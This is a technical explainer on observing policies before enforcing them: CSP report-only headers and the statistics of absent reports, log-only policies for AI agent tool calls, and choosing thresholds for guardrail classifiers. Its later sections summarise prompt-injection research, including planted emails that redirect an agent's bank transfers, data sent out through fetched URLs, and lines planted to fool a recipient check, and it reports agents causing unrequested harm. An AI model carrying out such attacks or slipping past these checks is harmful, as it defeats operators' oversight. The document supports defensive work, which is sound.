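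The crawler missed a resource on site D that loaded only when someone submitted content. On site B, it found nine valid entries that visitors' browsers had not reported, because the server had mistakenly not sent the CSP header on a small part of the site. Without the header, browsers had no policy to check there, so waiting longer for reports would not have revealed those entries.

Where the header was present on site B, visitors took about two weeks to produce at least one report for every valid entry. All but two entries, an image loaded over `https` and an embedded YouTube video, appeared within the first two days. If the researchers had begun enforcing the policy on the third day, the video would have stopped working.

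False entries accumulate during a longer wait, because new ones kept arriving at a fairly constant rate. In the second week, somebody would have had to sort through many of them to find the YouTube video.

On some sites, the list of legitimate resources keeps growing. The researchers crawled the BBC's site five times. The first crawl produced 285 entries, and the next four added 34, 61, 13 and 53 more, mostly for advertising. The first crawl of CNN's site produced 116 entries, and no later crawl added more than four. CNN loaded its advertisements in a separate frame, to which the main page's policy does not apply, while the BBC loaded them directly into the page. For a site built like the BBC's, moving the advertisements into a separate frame would help far more than observing the site for longer.

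Repeated automated visits can also differ because a page's behaviour may depend on the time, random values or the available computing resources, as Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Web Execution Bundles*. A single clean visit is good evidence that the resources it loads belong to the site, but it may miss others that the site uses.

### The mathematics of silence

Suppose that a share p of the shop's sessions use the forgotten instalment script, where a session is one visit by one customer. Suppose also that sessions are independent, meaning that whether one customer uses the script tells us nothing about the next. A single session then fails to reveal the script with probability 1 − p. To find the chance that n sessions all fail to reveal it, we multiply 1 − p by itself n times:

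```
chance of missing the behaviour = (1 − p)^n
```

If one session in 10,000 uses the script, p is 0.0001, and the chance of seeing no uses in 10,000 sessions is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. Groups of 10,000 sessions contain one use on average, but some contain two or three, so others contain none.

The owner needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing the script at least once. The chance of missing it in all n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0001, setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000.

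The owner usually faces the reverse problem. No report has arrived after n sessions, and the question is how common an unseen behaviour could still be. Taking logarithms of the same equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

```
95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n
```

If the true share were above this bound, a run this long without a report would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the share is below the bound also depends on what the owner believed beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

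| Sessions without a report | Chance of missing a behaviour in 1 session in 10,000 | 95% upper bound on an unseen behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | about 1 session in 330 |
| 10,000 | 37% | about 1 session in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | about 1 session in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | about 1 session in 33,000 |

Whether a bound is good enough depends on what happens after enforcement. If the shop has a million sessions a month, a behaviour that produced no reports in 30,000 sessions could still affect up to 100 sessions a month. That may be tolerable for a decorative font, but probably not for a payment method.

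These figures also apply to only one behaviour. Suppose the shop has 20 forgotten scripts, each used independently in one session in 10,000. After 30,000 sessions, the owner has a 5% chance of missing any particular script, but a 64% chance of missing at least one. To have a 95% chance of catching all 20, the owner needs about 60,000 sessions. This helps explain how Wikimedia could count reports for a couple of months and still break scripts with little traffic.

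### Sampling and lost reports

A busy site may send its report-only header with only some of its pages to limit the number of reports. Weissbacher and colleagues requested Google's front page 1,000 times and received a CSP header in 0.8% of the responses. For Etsy, an online marketplace, the figure was 0.45% (nine of 2,000). Both companies were looking for unencrypted files on encrypted pages, and such files are common enough to show up in a small sample.

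Rare behaviours are another matter. If a site sends the header on a share s of the relevant page loads, and a share r of the resulting reports arrive, then a behaviour in a share p of sessions produces a visible report in only p × s × r of them. The number of sessions needed for 95% confidence becomes:

```
n ≈ 3 / (p × s × r)
```

This assumes that each affected session loads the relevant page once and causes one report. At Google's sampling rate of 0.8%, finding the shop's instalment script would take 3.75 million sessions instead of 30,000. If a fifth of the reports also go missing, the total rises to about 4.7 million. A shop with 100,000 sessions a month would have to wait almost four years, so small sites should usually send the header with every page.

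W3C's design doesn't guarantee that reports are delivered, so it's hard for a site owner to know what share of them arrive. The owner could estimate the share by placing a harmless violation on a known number of page loads and counting the reports that come back. The estimate should be separate for each browser.

The formula accounts only for random losses. If a large customer's administrators have turned off CSP reporting, r is zero for its whole staff and n is infinite. The missing header on site B had the same effect by making s zero.

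### Month ends and heavy users

Sessions are rarely independent. Suppose the shop's business customers settle their accounts on the last day of each month, using a page that has its own script. An observation window from the 3rd to the 24th could include a million sessions with no chance of revealing that script. The 3/n bound would be very low, but it would apply only to the period observed.

The owner should therefore choose the window based on the calendar as well as the number of sessions. It should cover at least one full cycle of recurring work, such as payroll or the monthly accounts. If an annual sale or a tax deadline is too far away to wait for, someone can run the related task while the candidate policy is in report-only mode.

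The assumption also fails when users behave the same way on every visit. Suppose the shop's 30,000 silent sessions came from 3,000 customers who each visited ten times. If a few customers always pay in instalments and the rest never do, repeat visits add no information. The effective sample is then 3,000 customers, and the upper bound is about one customer in 1,000. If the shop has 50,000 customers, up to 50 of them could lose their usual way of paying.

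The same calculation applies to the retailer's support agent. If all the $2,000 refunds go to a few business customers, thousands of conversations with other customers won't include one.

Site D's 7.1 million reports came from 14,400 IP addresses. The mean was about 490 reports per address but the median was only 85, so a minority of addresses must have sent far more than the rest, which suggests that real use can be very uneven. An address only roughly corresponds to a person, since an office may share one and a phone may use several in a day, but counting addresses is still better than treating every report as an independent observation.

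### Counts and denominators

Browsers send nothing when a page works, so the reports alone cannot show how common a problem is. Suppose the shop receives 200 reports about the instalment script one week and 400 the next. If the number of checkouts rose from 10,000 to 40,000, the share of checkouts with a report fell from 2% to 1%. To calculate this share, the owner must get the number of checkout pages sent with the policy from the shop's own server.

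Counting every report can overstate how many sessions a violation affects, because a browser may report one script twice and a customer may reload the page several times. The owner should instead count the sessions with at least one report of a given violation, then divide by the number of sessions that received the policy.

Raw report totals often reflect how busy a page is. *CSP is Awesome* (2014), an engineering post from the review site Yelp, shows the volume of reports dropping rapidly after the company fixed a single page. The fix helped visitors to that page, but the drop doesn't measure how many other faults remained.

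A few small mistakes in a policy can also produce an enormous number of reports. In *Just how much traffic can you generate using CSP*, Helme describes how Envato, a company with several busy marketplaces, began sending reports to his collection service with a policy that left out Google Analytics and Google Ads. Traffic reached about 45,000 requests per second on each of the four machines that received reports. The hosting company mistook it for an attack and cut the machines off.

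Envato added the two missing entries, but one machine was still receiving 7,000 to 8,000 requests per second. Helme recorded a minute of traffic and found that nearly all of it came from Safari on Macs. A bug made Safari ignore any allowed address that didn't start with `http` or `https`, so it reported every file on every page. Dividing the reports by browser and by page loads would have pointed to the cause sooner than the total did.

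The flood also caused reports to be lost. Helme's service limited how many it would accept from each account, so it rejected most of Envato's. When the machines went offline, his other customers presumably lost reports too. An owner who looks only at stored reports could mistake an overloaded collector for a week with few violations, so the collector should also record how many reports it rejects.

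### Personal data in reports

Violation reports contain more information about visitors than their purpose suggests. A page address in a report from a medical site may reveal which illness someone was reading about, and a code sample could include a customer's name. The collecting server also receives the IP address that sent each report.

False reports can also reveal what people have installed. The reports Hunt received showed which of his visitors used Honey, and those collected by Weissbacher and colleagues identified people with a particular antivirus scanner or a file-sharing extension, though none of these visitors had chosen to tell the site.

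The choice of collector affects how easily someone can connect a report to a person. If the collector has the same origin as the page (the same scheme, host and port), the browser sends the site's cookies with reports delivered through the newer Reporting API, so the owner can see which account was logged in. Chrome for Developers says this is useful for seeing whether one account keeps causing the same error. A collector run by another company doesn't receive the cookies, but that company then holds the page addresses and everything else in the reports.

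A security engineer whom West quotes wrote on a W3C mailing list that the real security boundary is the choice of a trusted collector, because reports contain sensitive data even without code samples. Besides removing the samples, an owner can delete everything after the question mark in each address as the report arrives, unless it is needed for sorting.

Privacy conflicts with the need to count customers, because an owner who deletes every identifier cannot tell ten visits by one person from one visit each by ten people. One compromise is to replace each account name with a random label and delete the labels when the observation window closes. The owner can still count the customers behind a violation, but a stolen copy of the reports would not contain their account names.

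## Log-only policies for the tool calls of AI agents

A browser checks a page's scripts at fixed points, but an AI agent's action may pass through several programs, and the operator can put a check in any of them. The check's location determines which actions are logged and how much the operator learns about each one.

### Where an operator can check an action

Suppose a coding agent, which writes and runs software for a developer, uploads a spreadsheet. The model requests the `shell` tool with the command `curl --data @sales.csv https://files.example/upload`.

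The agent program, which runs the model and passes its requests to tools, has the most context because it holds the tool's name, the full command and the conversation that led to it. Docker's *Permissions* describes rules for this kind of program, such as `shell:cmd=sudo*`, which matches any command beginning with "sudo". Docker warns that these checks run on the client side. They help prevent accidents but aren't a security boundary for an untrusted agent.

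A gateway between the agent and its tools receives the tool's name, the details of the call and the caller's identity, but usually not the conversation. It would miss this upload if the agent program runs shell commands itself, so an empty gateway log is no evidence about what the agent does in the shell.

An operating-system sandbox confines the processes that the agent starts. It can record that `curl`, or a script the agent wrote to do the upload, opened `sales.csv`. But it has no access to the user's request, so it can't distinguish a theft from an upload the user asked for.

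The last place to check an agent's tool calls is the network. NVIDIA says that in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, a proxy checks the destination, port and calling program of each outgoing connection. Unless the operator also turns on inspection of web requests, the proxy can't distinguish downloads from uploads. Coder sells a similar firewall for coding agents. It filters by domain and type of web request.

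### Common defaults in 2026

When a person works alongside an agent, a common default is to allow reads and ask before anything else. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the software-development platform, lets tools that only retrieve information run without asking, but requires the user to approve calls to tools that write or delete. Docker's agent program has nearly the same default. For unattended runs, Docker also offers a "restricted" mode that runs calls it considers safe and denies the rest unless a custom rule covers them.

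Some evidence suggests that allowing reads is reasonable. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested an automatic check on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data didn't let any more attacks reach their harmful step, but exempting a tool that fetches web pages did, because an agent can send data out in the address it requests. A rule that allows all "read" tools may therefore be too broad.

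Unlike report-only mode, an approval prompt interrupts the work, but it also records a judgement about whether the call was legitimate. A log-only entry lacks that judgement, so somebody has to add it later.

Settings with the same name can have different effects. In Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, written for an agent that manages cloud systems, an "ask" rule pauses the agent in one mode and approves the call automatically in another. GitLab doesn't apply its rules when an agent's workflow runs on an automated build server. It also hides forbidden tools from the agent, so the agent has no reason to call them, and an operator who wants to relax such a rule can't use denied calls to estimate demand for the tool.

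A Docker sandbox blocks every network destination by default until somebody adds an allow rule. By contrast, Microsoft says that Entra, its service that gives users and programs access to a company's resources, allows every access request from an agent unless a policy blocks it.

A restrictive list of tools may still leave the details of each call unrestricted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three frameworks for building agents. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each call by default. A support agent with permission to issue refunds could therefore issue a refund of any size.

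### How AgentCore reaches a decision

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore has the most detailed documentation of log-only policies among the products discussed here. In AgentCore, a policy is a single statement that permits or forbids certain calls, and a policy engine holds a set of policies. Each policy is either active or log-only.

The engine combines the active policies using two rules. Under default-deny, it denies any call that no permission covers. Under forbid-wins, a single matching prohibition denies the call, however many permissions cover it. Together:

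```
allowed = at least one active permission matches
          AND no active prohibition matches
```

The engine also evaluates the log-only policies on every call, but keeps their results out of this decision. The operator can separately set the whole engine to log-only, in which case the gateway records the engine's decision and ignores it. The two settings give four combinations:

| | Active policy | Log-only policy |
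|---|---|---|
| Enforcing engine | The policy counts towards the decision, and the gateway applies it. | The engine logs the policy's result but leaves it out of the decision. |
| Log-only engine | The policy counts towards a decision that the gateway only logs. | The engine logs the policy's result separately, and the gateway blocks nothing. |

An operator whose agent has never had any policies should start with a log-only engine. This is the only way to see what default-deny would block without enforcing it, because an enforcing engine denies every call that no active permission allows. The permissions under test should be active, because if they are log-only too, the engine will log a denial for every call.

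Putting the engine in log-only mode also suspends every existing prohibition. If some rules already protect customers' money, it is safer to keep the engine in enforcement mode and test new policies one at a time.

Switching a prohibition to log-only lets more calls through, but switching a permission to log-only can block calls. The engine stops applying the permission, so it denies every call that only this permission covered. An operator who only wants to observe an existing permission for a while could therefore stop the agent from working.

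An operator can easily enforce a policy by accident, because AgentCore enforces new policies unless the operator specifies otherwise. It is also easy to mistake a log-only policy for an enforced one. The list of policies can show a log-only policy as "ACTIVE", because AgentCore reports a policy's status separately from its enforcement mode.

### Matches, flips and incomplete evaluations

AgentCore publishes three counts for log-only policies. `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests that a policy applied to. `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` counts the decision flips among them. `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete` counts evaluations that the engine didn't finish.

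A flip means that a prohibition would block a request the engine now allows, or that a permission would allow one the engine now denies. If a permission has many flips, it may be too broad.

AWS describes the flip count as the main signal for deciding whether to activate a policy, and says a sustained zero means activation won't block current traffic. This holds for traffic the engine fully evaluated, but rare requests may not have appeared yet (the 3/n bound indicates roughly how rare).

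A count of zero flips is much weaker evidence when some evaluations are incomplete. Suppose the engine evaluates a prohibition on 10,000 requests, records no flips and leaves 200 evaluations incomplete. Any of those 200 could have been a flip, so the prohibition might block up to 2% of requests. If all 10,000 evaluations had been complete, the 3/n bound would have been about 0.03%.

### Two prohibitions and the same refund

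Suppose the retailer now runs its support agent behind an enforcing AgentCore engine. The only active policy permits refunds under $5,000. The refund tool takes the refund amount and the order's age as inputs.

The operator adds two log-only prohibitions. One forbids refunds of $1,000 or more, and the other forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Five requests arrive:

| Refund | Age of order | Current decision | Amount prohibition | Age prohibition |
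|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 10 days | Allowed | No match | No match |
| $2,000 | 20 days | Allowed | Flip | No match |
| $60 | 120 days | Allowed | No match | Flip |
| $2,000 | 200 days | Allowed | Flip | Flip |
| $6,000 | 30 days | Denied | Match, no flip | No match |

The engine compares each log-only policy with the active policies and ignores the other log-only policies. Each prohibition therefore has two flips, but together they would block three requests, not four, because both flip the $2,000 refund on the 200-day-old order. For any two prohibitions, the number of newly blocked requests is:

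```
blocked by either = flips of first + flips of second
                    − requests that both flip
```

The totals don't show how many requests were counted under more than one policy. If the amount prohibition has 120 flips in a month and the age prohibition has 80, activating both would block between 120 and 200 requests. To find the exact number, the operator needs the traces, which record each request in detail and list the policies that would have changed its outcome. The gateway produces traces only if the operator has turned tracing on.

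The overlap also means that amending one prohibition may not be enough to allow a refund. Suppose the refund on the 200-day-old order went to a good business customer, and the operator exempts business customers from the amount prohibition. The age prohibition would still forbid the refund.

Activating the prohibitions one at a time avoids this confusion. Once the amount prohibition is active, the engine already denies the refund on the 200-day-old order, so adding the age prohibition would flip only one decision on the same five requests.

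### A zero that goes out of date

Suppose the operator also writes a log-only prohibition on refunds of $5,000 or more, as a safeguard in case someone raises the limit by mistake. The prohibition matches the $6,000 request but doesn't flip it, because no permission covers that request and the engine already denies it. After a month, the prohibition has many matches and no flips.

A colleague then permits refunds of up to $10,000 for business customers. Every such refund of $5,000 or more would now be a flip. If the operator activates the prohibition because there were no flips last month, it will block these refunds.

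The flip count was accurate only for the prohibition combined with the old permissions. The operator should start a new observation window whenever an active policy changes. The operator should be especially wary of a prohibition with many matches and no flips, because other rules are currently hiding its effect.

### Removing a permission

Suppose the operator wants to lower the limit by replacing the permission for refunds under $5,000 with one for refunds under $1,000. Adding the narrower permission in log-only mode won't show any changed decisions. It will match most refunds, but the broader permission already allows them all.

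This zero shows only that adding the narrower permission would change nothing. Removing the broad one would deny both $2,000 refunds in the table, but the log-only counts for the new permission don't include them.

Docker's network rules have the same property. Its "Open" rule set allows every destination, and "Balanced" allows only a shorter list. A user who selects both still allows every destination, because Docker combines the lists.

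The amount prohibition is a better test because it forbids exactly what the narrower permission leaves out. In this example, its two flips are the two refunds that would stop. But if a separate permission let managers approve large refunds, the prohibition would overstate the effect of removing the broad permission, because it would also override the managers' permission.

This problem is smaller in CSP because a report-only header contains a complete policy, so a website owner can test removing a server by leaving it out. A log-only policy in AgentCore is one policy added to the existing set, so testing a removal takes more work.

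### How other systems handle it

Gateways from other companies offer similar modes. Google Cloud's *Configure IAM agent policies* recommends setting up its Agent Gateway in dry-run mode first, and a Google tutorial covers the move from dry run to enforcement. Four other systems check different things, and their defaults differ too:

- In Microsoft Entra, an administrator can decide which agents have access to which company resources. A guide from Microsoft explains how to test such policies.
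- OpenShell can apply rules to an agent's individual web requests, as NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices* explains.
- Lumen, from the security company Wazuh, inspects what employees and coding agents exchange with AI services. Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce* describes its modes.
- Agent libOS is a research system for running agents that change their own tools. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, includes an optional shadow mode for a classifier that assesses requests for approval.

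| System | What it logs | Default | How to switch on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra | Whether a policy would have blocked an agent's access | Access allowed unless a policy blocks it | Change the policy from "Report-only" to "On" |
| OpenShell | Web requests that break the rules for a listed server | Unlisted servers blocked, but rule violations on listed servers only logged | Set `enforcement` to `enforce` |
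| Lumen | Each match with a rule, and the action a stricter policy would have taken | Monitoring, through two separate settings | Assign a policy that blocks, and set the computer to "Enforcing" |
| Agent libOS | What the outcome would have been with the classifier's assessment | Off | Choose an enforcement mode, which has limited powers |

Microsoft's guide shows how to create an Entra policy that blocks all agents except those the company has approved, and how to set it to report-only. The policy applies when an agent requests access to a resource, so the administrator learns that the policy would have blocked the agent, but not what the agent did with the resource. For an agent that uses its own identity, a policy can only block access, and the only condition Microsoft lists is the estimated risk that somebody has compromised the agent. Some agents also have user accounts, which need a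 separate policy, so a report-only test on agent identities doesn't cover them.

By default, OpenShell's proxy blocks an agent's connections to unlisted servers. If the agent breaks a rule about what it may do on a listed server, the proxy logs the violation but still forwards the request. So if an operator writes a rule against uploads and doesn't change the default setting, the proxy will log uploads to listed servers without stopping them.

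NVIDIA recommends starting with a short list of allowed servers and using the log of denied requests to add missing ones. This method reveals a dependency only after blocking it, which may be tolerable for one developer's coding agent but would be a poor way to discover which refunds business customers rely on.

Lumen's console shows how many interactions the policy would have blocked in the last 24 hours, but Lumen's two settings can make a zero misleading. Under the default policy the number is always zero, because every rule is set to log. For a useful count, the administrator first has to assign a policy that blocks or redacts and leave the computer on "Monitoring".

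In version 2.10.0 and earlier, four of Lumen's components ignore the "Monitoring" setting and follow the policy, so assigning a blocking policy to measure its effects would start enforcing it in those components. Even on current versions, an administrator can skip the measurement with a button that assigns a recommended policy and enforces it immediately. Wazuh suggests using the button for trials on a few machines and recommends measuring first for larger groups.

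After Agent libOS switches from shadow mode to enforcement, it can automatically deny a request only for a fixed set of violations that ordinary code can verify. The classifier's findings can send a request to a person or prevent an automatic approval, but they cannot grant or deny anything. Zhang limits the classifier this way because its findings may be wrong.

These documents are good evidence of how log-only modes work, but they provide almost no evidence of how often using them prevents breakage. None measures how well a log-only period predicted what broke after enforcement, and there appears to be no independent measurement for any of these products. Zhang reports no wrongful denials in 119 test cases, but that result covers the whole runtime and doesn't test the shadow mode's predictions.

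### Replaying recorded calls

An operator can also save an agent's calls and test a revised policy on them later. ShadowAudit's *Observe Mode Rollout*, the guide to a small open-source tool, recommends doing this between observation and enforcement. The operator exports the log and runs a command that applies the revised policy to the recorded calls and compares the results.

Replay can test the removal of a permission. The operator can apply the complete new set of policies to the five refunds, with the $1,000 permission replacing the $5,000 one, and see both $2,000 refunds change from allowed to denied. This takes minutes instead of another month of observation and requires no change to the live system.

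A related method is to start a new run of the agent on a fixed task whenever someone proposes a policy change. *Sandbox / Dry-Run Mode*, a documentation page for the open-source gateway AI Agent Assembly, gives a script that rejects the change if the policy would have denied any action. The script counts only denials, so it would accept a change that sent every action to a person for approval. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so a single run may miss the behaviour that the policy breaks.

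### What the log must contain

A replay can only use what is in the log. If the retailer's log contains the tool's name but not the refund amount, the operator can count refunds but can't test a limit on their size. Many useful rules also depend on earlier events.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In each of two runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attack, the account number appears only in an email that the attacker wrote. The tool names are identical in both runs, so a rule based only on those names has to treat the runs the same way.

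The researchers measured the difference by replaying recorded runs, without running any agent. A rule against any transfer without prior approval flagged 11 of 25 harmless banking runs (44%). A rule against transfers to recipients missing from earlier account data flagged six (24%). The second rule also flagged fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%.

The 24% comes from only 25 runs, so its 95% interval is wide, from 11.5% to 43.4%. But the better rule also removed 75 false alarms in a larger set of 700 harmless banking runs from many models. It couldn't have added any, because it flags only transfers that the simpler rule also flags.

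Earlier events are useful evidence only if an attacker can't fake them. When the researchers planted one line that made the attacker's account look like a known recipient, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed the check. They fixed this by trusting an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule flagged the same harmless runs as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

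The recordings contained no approvals or times. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs checked for approvals had one, because the user speaks only once, at the start, and has no chance to approve anything. Without times, a replay can't test a rule that allows an export within 24 hours of the customer's consent, because it can't determine how long after consent the export happened.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event:

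- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the action, the object and the recipient
- where the information came from and whether that source is trusted
- the approval, if there was one
- the state of the system before and after

Shah and Kathrotia also recommend recording how many times the agent has used each approval, because an agent that retries a task may use one approval several times. They tested their fuller records on 240 simulated runs, half of them with deliberate faults. They found 16.7% of the faults from a log of tool calls alone and 98.3% from the full records. They chose the faults to suit the kinds of event their system records, so the gap would probably be smaller for other faults. Storage space is a weak objection to keeping fuller records, at least for text, because theirs averaged only 711 bytes per action.

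Privacy is a stronger objection, because details such as recipients and messages are often personal. Lumen protects each sensitive value by replacing it with a label before storage, so nobody can later test a revised detector on the original values. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping full text in a separate store with restricted access.

### What a replay measures

Kekatos and colleagues caution that their figures count the runs in which a rule would have denied a call, not the tasks that would have failed. After a denial, an agent might find another way to do the task or give up, and the recording contains neither. Everything recorded after the first newly denied call is also doubtful, because the agent might not have made the later calls if that one had been denied.

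What a policy counts as a violation can greatly change how many harmless tasks it flags. Shavit's audit uses a model to list the tools and details that a task should need, then checks each recorded call against that list. Its strictest form cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3% of runs but flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A milder form, which let the agent read the user's own data freely and ignored the order of calls, cut successful attacks to 4.3% and blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks.

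But the 8.8% includes only tasks with an outright block. The audit flagged at least one call in 27.6% of harmless tasks, and the 4.3% was calculated as if flagged calls didn't go ahead either. An operator who wants that much protection should expect to interrupt about 28% of harmless tasks, unless a person or another model clears some of the flags.

Shavit also tried a small live test with a newer agent. None of the attacks succeeded even without the audit, so the test couldn't show whether the audit would have stopped them.

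## Choosing thresholds for AI guardrail classifiers on live traffic

A guardrail classifier returns a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator has to choose the threshold for a match. A match in the log may be a correct detection or a mistake by the classifier. With a $1,000 refund limit, by contrast, anyone can see from the amount that a $2,000 refund breaks it, and the operator only has to decide whether to allow such refunds.

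Suppose the retailer wants to block threats of violence sent to its support agent. A customer writes that a knife from the shop slipped and cut her hand, and the classifier scores the message 0.72. With a threshold of 0.7, the gateway would block this safety complaint, which the retailer needs to read, while a threshold of 0.8 would let it through along with any real threat that scored 0.75. In log-only mode, the operator can read both kinds of message before choosing a threshold.

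### Four measures

Four numbers describe a classifier's performance at a given threshold:

- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags. The miss rate is the share it doesn't flag.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags.
- The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags. Developers often call it the refusal rate.

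The operator can read the flag rate straight from the log. For the other three, somebody has to decide which requests were harmful.

### From scores to a threshold

AWS documents a procedure for choosing a threshold with AgentCore's log-only policies:

1. Create a log-only policy with a reasonable guess, such as 0.7.
2. Collect scores from days or weeks of real traffic.
3. Label some requests as benign or malicious. Without an existing labelled set, take samples from the high scores (0.8–1.0), the ambiguous middle (0.4–0.7) and the low scores (0–0.2).
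4. Compare thresholds. With a labelled test set, compute precision and recall at each one.
5. Update the policy with the chosen threshold and activate it. In AWS's example, this is 0.65.

AWS's sampling ranges leave out scores from 0.7 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.65 would block every message in that range, even though nobody had reviewed any of them. It is safer to divide the whole scale into bands and sample from each.

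AWS's documentation is also inconsistent about which scores are recorded. According to the procedure, every request gets a score, but the metric's description mentions only requests that matched the policy. If only matching requests are recorded, a log-only threshold of 0.7 would leave no low or middle scores to sample. Operators can avoid this by setting the log-only threshold close to zero during the observation window, then calculating from the scores what a higher threshold would have blocked.

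Suppose the retailer's classifier scores 100,000 messages in a month, and staff label a sample from each band:

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Threats found | Estimated threats in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 400 | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2,000 | 400 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 7,400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0–0.2 | 90,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The last column scales the number of threats in each sample up to the whole band. In the second row, 20% of the labelled messages were threats, so the estimate for all 400 messages in the band is 80. Scaling is essential because the staff labelled every message in the top band but fewer than 1 in 200 in the bottom one. Adding up the raw samples would give a threat rate of about 10%, while the scaled estimate is 0.24%, or 240 in 100,000 messages.

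The operator can now compare thresholds:

| Threshold | Messages flagged | Precision | Estimated recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 60% | 50% | 0.08% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 33% | 83% | 0.40% |
| 0.4 | 2,600 | 9% | 100% | 2.37% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 catches 80 more threats and blocks 320 more harmless messages. Lowering it again to 0.4 catches another 40 threats but blocks another 1,960 harmless messages. The recall figures are much less certain than the others because they depend on the assumption that the two lowest bands contain no threats.

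### Where the labels come from

Users' past approvals of an agent's actions may be unreliable labels for choosing a classifier's threshold, because users sometimes approve dangerous actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports evidence of this from Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier decides on many of the tool calls that a user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

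Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment. People may be more careful with their own projects. Even so, an approval in a log is weak evidence that a command was harmless. The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who label samples for hours may tire in the same way.

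Labelling mistakes distort the estimate most in the lowest band. Each message labelled there stands for 225 others, so marking a single harmless message as a threat would almost double the retailer's estimate of 240. A second person should check every low-scoring message labelled as a threat.

### When harm is rare

The retailer's threats are fairly common at about 1 message in 400. Many guardrails look for something much rarer, and then even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that the classifier has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

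```
harmful requests flagged  = 100 × 0.90      = 90
harmless requests flagged = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
precision                 = 90 / 1,090      ≈ 8%
```

The classifier raises about 11 false alarms for every correct detection because the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is only about 1 in 10,000. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000 harmless requests.

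Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the system does with a flagged request. If it blocks the request, 1 harmless request in 1,000 fails, which many operators could tolerate. If it suspends the customer's account instead, about 11 innocent customers could lose access for every guilty one.

### Harm that nobody flagged

Suppose the operator labels all 1,090 flagged requests and finds that 90 are harmful. Recall is 90% if the traffic contained 100 harmful requests, but 9% if it contained 1,000. The flagged requests look the same in both cases, so the operator cannot tell from them alone whether the classifier catches most harmful requests or misses most of them.

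The operator therefore has to sample requests that the classifier did not flag, but a random sample would have to be very large. If 10 of almost 999,000 unflagged requests are misses, the operator would have to label about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same 3/n bound.

The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Finding no threats in 400 messages from the lowest band is consistent with threats making up as much as 0.75% of the band, or 675 of its 90,000 messages. Recall at a threshold of 0.6 could therefore be as low as 22% instead of 83%.

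The operator can look for misses in other ways too:

- Plant known examples of harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test Claude Code's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.
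- Run a second detector and read the requests on which the two disagree. This works best if the detectors make different mistakes.
- Search complaints and incident records for harmful requests, then look up their scores. This finds only harm that somebody noticed.

Reviewing more flagged cases can't show how much harm occurred in unflagged ones. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates are useful only for comparing flagged sessions.

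### Putting a price on each error

The best threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept to prevent one miss, as well as on precision and recall. One way to choose a threshold is to limit false positives. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for information about chemical weapons. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits. One limit was that the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

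Another way to choose a threshold is to weight each kind of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The paper chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as the miss rate.

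This weighting seems to treat false alarms as worse than misses, but it applies to rates, and there are far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful. Minimising 10 × false-positive rate + miss rate gives the same threshold as minimising total cost when:

```
cost of one miss / cost of one false alarm = (1 − h) / (10 × h)
```

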